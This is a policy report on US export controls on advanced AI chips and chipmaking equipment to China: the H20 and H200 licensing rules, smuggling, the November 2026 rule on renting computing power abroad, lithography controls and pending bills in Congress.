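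The link speed of Nvidia's A100 was exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut it to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s and called that chip the H800. Neither chip lost any arithmetic power, so an H800 was about as good as an H100 for jobs that needed little communication between chips.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density. Nvidia could now restore the fast links but had to reduce computing power. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with most of its computing power disabled, leaving it with 15% of the H100's TPP. A smaller die would have been cheaper to make but would have raised the density above the limit.

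The H20 was still very useful for inference, the running of a finished model. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read much of the model from memory. Inference speed is therefore often limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. BIS had limited arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, just as inference was becoming a much larger share of the work.

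The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That summer the administration agreed to license the H20 after all. In return, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The deal was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging for licence applications.

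Beijing advised against buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share, and Nvidia stopped making the chip in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

Nvidia had already prepared another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the limit of 1,400 set in April. In September, China's internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for this chip too (The Decoder, *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*).

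By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a similar workstation card, at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to expect only 5 to 10% of what they had asked for, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and BIS issued a rule allowing this the following month. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's competing MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, and BIS probably chose the limits with it in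 mind. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

The limits also allow weaker chips, such as the H100. This fixed an oddity that Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) pointed out in Trump's announcement, which had allowed the H200 but in theory left the older A100 and H100 restricted.

Meeting the limits is only the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires the exporter to certify several things:

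- Exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS counts this in TPP, from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- The sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States will test samples from every shipment there before export.
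- The buyer is not a military user, screens its own customers and will keep military users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must name any remote users from China and seven other countries.

The 50% cap prevents Nvidia from making another chip only for China, as it did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a Chinese quota of zero. The cap will also become more restrictive without a rule change, because American customers have moved on to Blackwell and Rubin and the H200's American total has almost stopped growing.

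The condition on foundry capacity is harder to meet. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes, and its lines for them were full in the second quarter of 2026, so a new H200 wafer for China would almost certainly take capacity that an American order could have used. Nvidia could avoid this by selling from stock. It had about 700,000 H200s in December 2025, including 100,000 joined to general-purpose processors, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. But Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, and by March Nvidia was restarting production for them.

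The rule only requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's technical specifications, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), says the tests verify "performance and security".

The tests also serve to bring the chips into the United States, which they would not enter if shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of advanced chips meant for customers outside the country, as described in Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The tariff on an H200 would be roughly $6,750 at the price of about $27,000 reported in December 2025. The government gets its share of the sale as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

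### Approved, shipped and installed

BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the numbers public on 19 November 2026 by releasing licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

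Most of the large approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. Nvidia could sell that many each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number to DiDi, to Kuaishou and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Baidu was approved for 43,000 Nvidia chips and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables, dated 11 May, mark all of these as "Approved, not shipped". The 879,000 total therefore counts chips that companies had permission to send, none of which had reached China by then.

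In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Beijing required the two companies to keep most of their US-approved chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

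Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says the figure covers all its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. At $27,000 each, that would buy about 90,000 H200s.

Reuters reported a much larger number in a story carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two people told the agency that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would count as exported to China even though Beijing does not yet consider them imported.

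The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. That many H200s would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. At least 300,000 of the approvals up to May were for AMD, which leaves no more than 579,000 for Nvidia. BIS may have approved more since then, and Nvidia or its distributors may still own unsold stock. Some chips may also have arrived without a licence. Until someone explains the gap, the figure is best treated as a rough claim.

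Nobody has published a count of the chips running in Chinese data centres. One of Reuters' sources said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands, plus any smuggled chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, so most of the approved chips may never be delivered. Nvidia gave no reason, but it was then under heavy scrutiny over suspected smuggling by a customer in Singapore.

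### Why Beijing limits purchases

China's government has changed its position on the H200 several times. After Trump's announcement, officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they reportedly agreed to let in several hundred thousand H200s. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but the companies had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July Chinese officials reportedly told some large companies that they could buy limited numbers, for training only. The total might be fewer than 200,000.

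The main reason is Beijing's goal of self-reliance, which large H200 imports would undercut. Chinese officials also reportedly worry that the chips contain hidden vulnerabilities. Sending the chips through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25% made this worry worse, because it also gives Washington access, in theory, to every chip before delivery.

Chinese companies would buy far more US chips if they could. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

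### Should the United States sell older chips?

Nvidia's simplest argument is that revenue from China would help pay for research on the next generations of chips. China once provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, and Huang has estimated the market at $50 billion a year, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. But Nvidia is not short of money. Its revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, and only about 2% of that came from licensed sales to China. It is currently struggling to make enough chips, and it can sell most of what it makes outside China.

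The argument about software is better. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes considerable effort. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, their code and models will keep working best on American hardware, including in the many other countries that use Chinese models. Huang has said that America "must win the support of every developer", including those in China (Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*). He argued in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

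This argument would be more convincing if Beijing were willing to cooperate. Beijing reportedly plans to use a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and domestic chips for inference. If that succeeds, China will get the most valuable use out of American chips without depending on them for most of its computing.

Supporters also hope that American sales will take customers from Huawei and leave it with less money to improve its chips. But if Huawei can already sell everything it makes, imported H200s add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The tripling of H200 prices and the rush for workstation cards suggest that China is short of chips of every kind. In a few years, when Chinese factories can make more, competition from Nvidia might seriously hurt Huawei, but Beijing could then protect it by refusing imports, as it does now.

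China's chip shortage is also the main reason not to sell. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and Chinese buyers told Reuters that no domestic chip could match it for training. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes Mast as saying at a House hearing in January that China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia's chips were sold there freely.

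Defenders of the sales reply that the H200 is an old chip and that the 50% cap keeps the United States ahead. One Blackwell B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, but a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking. On paper, the 879,000 approved chips have at least as much computing power as 380,000 B200s, enough for several very large data centres.

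Critics also worry about the Chinese military. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". The rule excludes military users, and Nvidia says its licences came with strict conditions. But 31% of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies that support China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

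Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't automatically make a company a military user under the export rules, so BIS may have followed its own policy. Enforcement is weaker, because once the chips are in China, BIS relies largely on the buyer to keep the army from using them. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that organisations linked to China's military had looked for H200s on the grey market.

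So far, the critics seem to be right that each sale adds to what China can do. Beijing's own limits have kept total sales small, so the sales have done very little to keep Chinese developers on American software.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon take part of the decision away from the administration. The original version of the AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would have given Congress 30 days to review certain chip licences before they took effect. Congress could have blocked a licence only by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually have needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

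The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, despite White House opposition. By November, the White House was contributing its own provisions on Chinese use of American chips in data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

The version now before Congress would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. BIS already refuses such sales almost automatically, but the administration could change that policy as quickly as it changed the one for the H200. A statutory ban would prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips in a trade deal.

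On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, but both chambers still have to pass the package. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence package. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips.

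## Smuggling, rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that can't legally import an American chip can still buy a smuggled one or rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Export lawyers generally thought renting was legal until November 2026, when the US government restricted it and said that some of it had already been illegal for three years.

### How chips reach China without a licence

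Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A reseller or data-centre company outside China orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and sells them on. After another sale or two, the servers are in China, but the manufacturer's records still show a customer in Southeast Asia.

Smuggling is profitable. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server containing eight H200s. The chips alone would cost $216,000 at the December 2025 price. Smugglers also have to pay for the rest of the server, and there may be several middlemen to pay, but the margin is still large.

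Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The range is wide because smugglers don't disclose their sales. But even the low end is more than three times the number of H200s that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter would have bought. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling has given China far more computing power than the H200 licences that Washington spent the year debating.

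Trade statistics can also help detect smuggling. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). This is weak evidence of smuggling, because data centres that legally rented chips to Chinese customers would have caused the same rise. Epoch AI therefore compared Malaysian customs records with Chinese ones. Servers that stay in a Malaysian data centre shouldn't appear in either country's records of trade with the other, so unexplained flows or mismatches suggest that some servers went on to China. The method is better at detecting smuggling than at measuring it, because customs categories mix AI servers with other computers, and goods that pass through Hong Kong may be recorded under a different origin.

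Criminal cases cover fewer chips but in more detail. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. These are allegations, and the prosecutors did not charge the company itself. According to the indictment, the servers went through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025. The indictment also describes non-working replicas set out for inspectors in place of the real servers.

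If all of those servers went to China, and each held eight chips and cost $300,000 (an illustrative price), this one alleged network would have supplied about 67,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Reaching the median would take about ten operations of that size or many smaller ones, which is a lot but not absurd.

US officials have also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese games company in 2023 and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. The Trump administration was divided over how to handle it, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Whether such a company's chips have been used legally can depend on where they are. If they are in its own data centres, it may only have been renting them out, but if they have gone to China, someone broke the law. Putting such a company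 on the Entity List cuts off its future supply but does not recover chips it already has.

### Location tracking

Nvidia has developed software that can estimate where a chip is from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. The check is therefore most useful for honest owners who want to show that they still have their chips.

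Nvidia's customers choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler presumably won't. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of location check compulsory for controlled chips. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's association, opposed the bill in March, objecting to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". That is a fair objection to requiring new hardware, but a weaker one to requiring a timing check like the one Nvidia has already built. The industry also has a commercial worry, since Chinese officials already suspect American chips of hidden vulnerabilities, and a compulsory tracker would give other foreign buyers reason to suspect them too.

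Tracking wouldn't help with renting, however, because a company in Shanghai can run jobs on a chip in Malaysia without the chip leaving its declared location.

### Why renting seemed legal

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. An engineer in Shanghai can run a job on a server in Malaysia without the server leaving the country. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

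In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the purpose as keeping such firms from getting chips through their foreign branches. The same test applies to headquarters in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

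This headquarters test covered exports "to or for" a Chinese company. The 2023 rule did not explicitly address whether chips were "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company bought them and rented them to it, and the industry went by the older advice.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last attempt at the problem was to limit how many chips left the United States at all. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence for advanced chips to every country in the world, with different treatment for three groups:

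- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips under a broad exception.
- Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap.
- China and other embargoed countries remained all but closed.

Small buyers got an allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Big American cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, as long as they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

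Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would eventually repeal it. The repeal took 18 months, during which the text stayed in the regulations. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) called this "regulatory purgatory" and warned that the Trump administration or a later one could start enforcing the rule.

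When BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a warning about renting. Supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies would now be a "red flag", a sign of possible trouble that an exporter must investigate, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a data centre that helped a Chinese company train an ordinary chatbot could reasonably conclude that it did not apply.

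The shelved rule also caused confusion about the headquarters test. In January 2025 BIS had moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too. BIS said on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it had not, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence. Legitimate operators could keep running the chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance did not settle whether a Malaysian-owned data centre could rent to Chinese customers. But China's commerce ministry called the US measures discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

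Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over access to chips through the cloud. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. It hasn't become law, and the administration issued its November rule without it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), take the unusual authorship as a sign that the agencies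 disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

Suppose a Japanese data-centre company wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to Chinese AI developers. Before November, the seller could ship the chips without a licence. Now it has to work out how much computing power the data centre provides, or will provide, to companies that fall under the headquarters test. If the total is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the seller needs a licence. Aggregate TPP is just the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

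12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

and the Japanese company's plan is well over it. The number is much smaller for newer chips, as the National Law Review calculated:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

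This limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for a small buyer, and a small fraction of what is needed to train a frontier model. BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

**Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a network connects them. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two linked buildings.

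This should work well against large training runs, because their chips have to exchange data constantly and so are linked almost by definition. Inference is easier to spread out, because a company can run separate copies of a finished model on a few servers each in unrelated data centres. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and stay under the limit at every one, although BIS could argue that balancing users' requests between the sites links them.

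The seller must obtain the checks the data centre has run on its own customers and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must cover whether people or companies in China or the other restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

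According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), computing power also counts if a Chinese company gets it through a middleman, such as a Singaporean customer that uses the Japanese data centre to train a model for the company.

**Later changes of use.** The Japanese company might buy the chips to serve domestic customers, then take on Chinese customers a year later. BIS treats that switch as a new transfer, and the data centre itself needs a licence for it. Sellers that ship chips without a licence must tell their buyers about this requirement in writing.

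Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Operators that fail to obtain one risk restrictions on their future chip supply. Shipments already under way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, but its suppliers must report the products, quantities and recipients to BIS every month. The data-centre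 control still applies to American operators abroad.

**Recommender systems.** Computing power doesn't count if a Chinese company uses it only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or video app does. The supplier must report the customer's name and the amount of computing power to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify, nor do recommenders that contain a generative model. The exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations, but it is hard to police because accelerators that run a video feed during the day can train a language model at night.

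The National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country haven't been exported. Under this rule alone, a Chinese company can rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but its supplier needs one to provide 1,000 in Japan. American authorities can, however, inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Japan.

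### Was renting illegal all along?

BIS also maintains that the 2023 headquarters test already covered some renting. On this reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves.

That surprised the industry, because BIS had twice told it that computing services were outside the agency's rules. WilmerHale also takes BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The firm doubts that existing law gives BIS authority for every part of the November rule.

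BIS's interpretation is plausible when a company builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant and orders chips to that tenant's specifications, since the chips can naturally be described as being for the tenant. It is much less plausible for a general cloud company that happened to rent 51% of its capacity to Chinese customers in a busy year. Penalising that company for what it did in 2024 would be hard to justify, but the new restrictions on future sales don't depend on the 2023 argument.

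The Chinese government objects to the whole approach. After the rule came out, Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who called it "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was regulating business between China and other countries, and complained that it went against understandings between the two governments. The complaint about jurisdiction has some force, since a contract for a Japanese company to rent computing power to a Chinese one may involve no American party. The US government answers that the chips are American technology and that the company accepted conditions when it bought them, though this is less convincing for chips bought before the conditions existed.

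BIS may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse export control status on host countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It will also consider how well a country enforces its own export controls when it reviews licence applications for the five. Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025, which should help its case. The United Arab Emirates has much better terms. Applications to ship chips there carry a presumption of approval, and some approved recipients need no licence.

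### Where the rule may leak

Smugglers can avoid the licence requirement for five named countries by going through another country. The Commerce Department can add countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, but usually it will do so only after the trade has moved. The data-centre control applies worldwide, so formally it has no such gap. But where there is no general licence requirement, the seller decides whether it needs a licence, using information from a customer who wants the chips, and BIS may never hear about the sale.

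Ownership is another weak point. The rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and a front company can hide both. The rule mentions restructurings and spin-offs as things the customer checks should catch. But a data centre in Jakarta has limited means of finding out who is behind a holding company in another country, and a strong incentive not to look closely at a customer who pays on time. The suspended rule on affiliates of Entity List companies won't help soon either. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has extended it.

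BIS has few inspectors abroad, and renting is harder to inspect than smuggling. An official who visits a data centre can count the servers and check their serial numbers, but would need the operator's records to see whose jobs they are running. BIS will probably depend on tips, companies that report themselves and sellers who are afraid of losing their export privileges. Big manufacturers and cloud companies will mostly comply, because they have much more to lose than a small operator set up to serve one Chinese customer.

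The rule may also push some buyers back to smuggling. While renting seemed legal, Chinese developers could get American computing power without the risks of the black market. If renting becomes difficult, smuggled chips will be worth more, which is a good reason to judge the rule together with whatever Congress does about tracking chips.

The rule's effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants. BIS will review applications from data centres case by case, and the rule doesn't set out which factors will count. H200 sales to China also go through case-by-case review, and by May BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had applied to sell. If it approved a similar share under this rule, Chinese companies would still have a good deal of rented computing power, with US permission. BIS has since published answers to common questions and filing instructions for exemptions,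 but Legal 500 lists as unresolved the more urgent question of what happens to a data centre that applies on time and still has no licence on 17 February.

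## Controls on chipmaking machines, memory and foundry services

If its own factories could make enough good accelerators, China would not need smugglers or foreign data centres. The United States therefore also restricts what those factories would need to make accelerators, and tries to keep Chinese chip designers from using foreign factories.

These controls may well stay effective longer than those on finished chips. A smuggled accelerator is outdated within a few years, whereas a lithography machine can print wafers for a decade or more. Machines are also much harder to smuggle. ASML sold 17 EUV machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML's own engineers install them in the buyer's factory. A machine also needs spare parts, software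 and repairs for as long as it runs, and a government can block these after the sale.

Export controls on chipmaking machines are weak when they come late, because the machines last so long. A machine that a Chinese factory bought in 2023 will probably still be working in the 2030s, and the US government can't take it back.

### Which machines China can buy

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

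narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k, which depends on the rest of the process, is about 0.3 in good production. The DUV light used for advanced chips has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In an immersion machine, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which reduces the narrowest line from 62 to 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine with a numerical aperture of only 0.33 can print lines of about 12 nanometres.

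No factory in China may have an EUV machine, even a factory owned by TSMC or Samsung. The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep the machines out in 2019, and the policy has held since. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says this is why China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

The main dispute now is over immersion machines, because a factory can use them to make 7-nanometre-class chips by printing each layer in several passes. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and later added two older models. These rules still allow sales under licence. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that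 Chinese factories, including some of SMIC's, could still get the older NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre-class chips, though slowly and with more defects.

The US rules on most other machines depend on the buyer. BIS restricts sales to factories that make advanced chips and to companies on the Entity List, while a factory that makes older chips can often buy the same equipment freely. BIS explains in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) that it wanted to limit advanced production without much harm to ordinary trade.

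A factory can change what it makes, and a company can move a machine to another building. Huali Microelectronics was reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai in 2026 while still off the Entity List. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's own network of factories, not all of them under export controls, spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. US officials can't easily check where machines end up, because they need Chinese permission to visit, which can take months, and Chinese security personnel escort them.

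### Where Dutch and Japanese rules are looser

The biggest difference between US controls and Dutch and Japanese ones is servicing. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China, so Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service machines in factories there that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, including machines they could no longer sell today, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML earned €3.3 billion from service and upgrades worldwide in the third quarter, 28% of its revenue (ASML, 2026).

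In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that some Chinese factories were using second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, which let them keep making 7-nanometre chips. Patel and colleagues note that Swiss companies that supply components such as vacuum valves face no matching controls.

Patel and colleagues found that allied governments often match a new US rule six months late or never, and that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. In its December 2024 rule, the US claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one chip made with US technology, which covers practically all such equipment built outside China. But BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls of their own, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

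The House committee found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024, China spent $38 billion with the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The controls of those years probably increased total sales for a while, because Chinese companies bought ahead of the next round.

### The MATCH Act

A bill introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. It would also place every factory of certain Chinese companies under a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and servicing. The April version named SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, but by June ChinaTalk listed only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The company-wide controls are meant to stop these companies from buying machines for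 an old factory and moving them to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains.

The administration would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent rules with the allies. If the allies refused, it would have to apply the US rules to their companies, mainly through the foreign direct product rule.

The bill isn't law yet and is in the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that the latest version would require ASML and others to get US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier draft would have banned such servicing. Servicing matters because a ban on new sales leaves China with every machine it already owns, and those machines would gradually lose precision and break down without their makers' help. Under the latest version, the administration would decide how much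 servicing to allow.

The ban on new sales, by contrast, would take the decision away from the president, as the AI Overwatch Act would for Blackwell-class chips. Beijing has denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a convenient target for export controls because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. They make it separately from the processors, so cutting off the supply hurts Chinese accelerators even if SMIC can make the logic dies. AI Frontiers estimates that HBM accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip.

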